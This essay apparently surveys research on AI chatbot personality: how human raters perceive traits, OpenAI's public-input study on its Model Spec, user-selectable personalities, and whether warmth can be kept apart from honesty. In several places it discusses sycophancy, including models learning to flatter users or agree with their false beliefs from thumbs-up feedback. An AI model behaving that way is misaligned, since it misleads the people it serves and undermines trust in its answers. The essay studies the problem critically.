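AI judges match people better when the trait is more obvious. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people each agreed with an AI judge on 91% of pairs, for traits that included sycophancy and impoliteness. But the judge had scored one reply in each pair below 20 and the other above 70, so these were easy cases. In *PERSONA* (2026), the average ratings of three experts correlated at about 0.91 with those of AI judges. Averaging hides any differences between the experts, and three experts are a narrow sample of users.

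The match was weaker for personal advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared two AI judges' ratings of advice with people's average ratings on qualities such as tone and understanding, and found correlations from 0.29 to 0.63. A judge that can tell gushing praise from an insult may still predict poorly whether a sympathetic reply will seem warm or fawning.

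### Whether people see the intended traits

Few studies test whether people recognise the character a developer intended, and those that do mostly use models given special instructions rather than models trained on a constitution. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 193 people each chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The researchers had instructed each version to be optimistic or pessimistic, rational or emotional, and authoritative or submissive.

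Participants correctly identified the chatbot's optimism or pessimism 89% of the time, its style of reasoning 74% of the time and its authority 59% of the time. Answering "I am not sure" counted as a mistake. When the chatbot was meant to be both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter of participants saw it as submissive. The researchers suggest that a cheerful tone conveys confidence and hides the signs of hesitation.

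Participants may have missed the hesitation partly because the chatbots showed little of it. An analysis of the chatbots' vocabulary found that the submissive versions said "I" and "me" more often than the authoritative ones, but didn't use significantly less certain language. Either way, a developer can't assume that two traits will both remain visible when combined in one model.

People also infer traits that the developer never specified. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a conversation with either an agreeable chatbot or a disagreeable one. On average, they rated the agreeable chatbot 5.0 for agreeableness and the disagreeable one 2.4. They also rated the agreeable chatbot as more conscientious (5.5 against 4.3), more emotionally stable and more intelligent. A constitution that specifies only kindness could therefore make a model seem more competent than it is.

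A rater's own personality can also affect how they perceive a character. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), introverts rated an introverted virtual character as more introverted than extroverts did. The researchers suggest that people may project their own traits onto the character, or that introverts may be more sensitive to signs of introversion.

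### Asking the public

If a company's employees shouldn't settle these questions alone, the company can ask other people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one such attempt, which used the rankings and explanations that also went into the CoVal dataset. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Participants ranked sample replies without reading the Model Spec. Each prompt had four replies. OpenAI generated three of them to reflect different views of the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies using the Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

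OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the replies again under the new wording, and OpenAI kept the suggestions that raised agreement. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method had missed, for example that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the responses of millions of people.

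The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, with different results:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
- **Deferred:** allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants supported.
- **Rejected:** allowing political content tailored to particular people or groups. Participants supported this too, but OpenAI feared targeted persuasion on a large scale.

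There is a good case for the rejection, because participants judged one prompt at a time and had no reason to think about what would happen if millions of people made the same request. The rejection also shows that the public's role was advisory. OpenAI chose the prompts, looked for preferences participants shared and made the final decisions. It didn't ask participants whether the finished proposals reflected what they meant.

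The 80% agreement could mean that nearly everyone agrees with the Spec on four prompts in five, or that a fifth of people disagree with it almost all the time. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the replies without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be little evidence that people endorse the Spec.

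The study is also a better guide to what a model should be willing to write than to how it should sound. Before the study, OpenAI had already settled on a default manner, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in that version, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they influenced the choice of manner. A similar study could test the default manner by giving people replies with the same content in several tones.

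### Letting users choose

OpenAI offers custom personalities because, it acknowledges, no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and asked for the old one back, while others welcomed the less effusive style. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. It later expanded ChatGPT's preset personalities, with options such as friendly, candid and efficient, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

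The two camps wanted opposite things, so no single default could have pleased both. The complaints don't show what most users wanted, though, since contented people rarely post about it, and tone wasn't the only thing that had changed.

A setting can, at least in principle. In the earlier example where 62% of users always want warmth and 38% always want bluntness, a model that is always warm suits 62% of them. If every user could switch, and did, the figure would be 100%. Many people never touch their settings, though. If only a quarter of those who want bluntness find the switch, the figure is

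0.62 + 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.715

so the default still decides what most of the minority gets.

Users who adjust a setting don't have to agree on what "warm" means, because each can keep adjusting it until the replies seem right. This only helps users who can notice the changes. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) gave participants sliders for a chatbot's personality, and most noticed the intended changes. One said that raising "decency" took the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful", and another found that more "vibrancy" made it warmer. But 15 people, a quarter of the participants, said the sliders made little difference.

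A user's preferred manner may also be wrong for the occasion. Kumar and colleagues compared AI models' advice with popular human replies to 1,280 personal problems posted on Reddit. An AI judge classed 46% of the human replies as supportive and constructive, and most of the rest as challenging, practical or unhelpfully indulgent. It classed 91% to nearly 100% of the replies from three leading models as supportive and constructive. The size of the gap varied with the judge, but the models' replies were always supportive more often than the human ones. Someone who sets a model to "warm" because they like sympathy after a bad day may still need it to challenge them about a risky loan.

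### Personalisation and flattery

Critics worry, with good reason, that a model that adapts to each user will learn to flatter. As described earlier, people tend to trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, and user feedback probably contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. A model trained on one user's ratings could learn that user's mistakes as well as their preferred tone.

The risk depends on how the model adapts. A thumbs-up can reward the model for agreeing with a particular false belief, but choosing "warm" from a menu can't, because the user chooses before seeing the reply. Menus still carry some risk, since a developer might tune the "warm" personality on thumbs-up ratings from the people who chose it, but they let a developer separate a request for a tone from approval of an answer.

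Defenders of personalisation reply that tone can vary while honesty and safety stay fixed. OpenAI applies a version of this in its Model Spec by giving instructions different levels of authority. Users can't override the hard safety rules. The model may adjust its tone without being asked if it infers from the conversation that someone wants short, casual answers. Users can override truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so the model shouldn't drift away from them because of a user's mood or style.

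Honesty is therefore less fixed in the Spec than the defence implies. A user who says "tell me I did brilliantly, whatever you think" has given an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that the user then knows why the model praised them. That is a reasonable safeguard for one reply, though a user could easily forget a standing instruction they gave months ago.

### Whether tone and honesty separate

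In the opening example, tone and honesty can be separated fairly well. "I'm so sorry" expresses sympathy without making a claim about the woman, while "You've handled today with real courage" makes a claim about her. A warm model and a blunt one could give her the same advice without flattering her. The warm one could say, "I'm so sorry. It's fine to wait until tomorrow if you'd rather sleep first." The blunt one could say, "Wait until tomorrow if you need sleep."

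Kumar and colleagues make the same separation when they score advice. One scale runs from challenging to soothing, and the other measures whether a reply supports a realistic view of the situation and the person's own ability to decide. Soothing and challenging replies can each score well or badly on the second scale.

Training a small model to imitate human advice made it challenge people more often. But in cases where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies were merely cynical. In a blind test, 178 people rated the trained models about 1.5 points lower than the original on truth and accountability, on a seven-point scale, and found their tone less fitting.

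A more careful method worked better. The researchers first trained the model on AI-written replies that took a similar approach to the human-written ones, then used reinforcement learning to improve the quality of its replies. In a second test, 159 raters liked this model about as much as the original in the moment and expected it to be more helpful in the long term, but also thought it more likely to do harm. Some of its challenges may have been harmful, or raters may have mistaken useful directness for cruelty. The ratings alone can't show which, because nobody followed up on people who had acted on the advice.

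Maiya and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. They tested their models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Model | Before training | Loving character | Flourishing character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 45.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 46.6% | 44.5% |

Qwen's score fell by about seven points with these two characters, several times the margin of error, although the researchers describe the characters' effect on the models' abilities as minimal. The character that tells hard truths lowered the score by almost as much as the loving one, and Gemma's score rose, so warmth isn't the obvious cause. Even so, changing a model's manner may also change its accuracy.

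A reply's tone can affect what a user believes even when the facts stay the same. Raters may see a hedge as evasive, or miss it when the model sounds cheerful, and they may think an agreeable model is more intelligent. Suppose a model tells two users that a treatment "might help", one in a bright tone and the other in a flat one. If the first user comes away more confident that it works, the personality setting has changed what the user believes as well as the tone. A developer could check for this by giving people the same facts under different personality settings and asking how confident they are in each fact.
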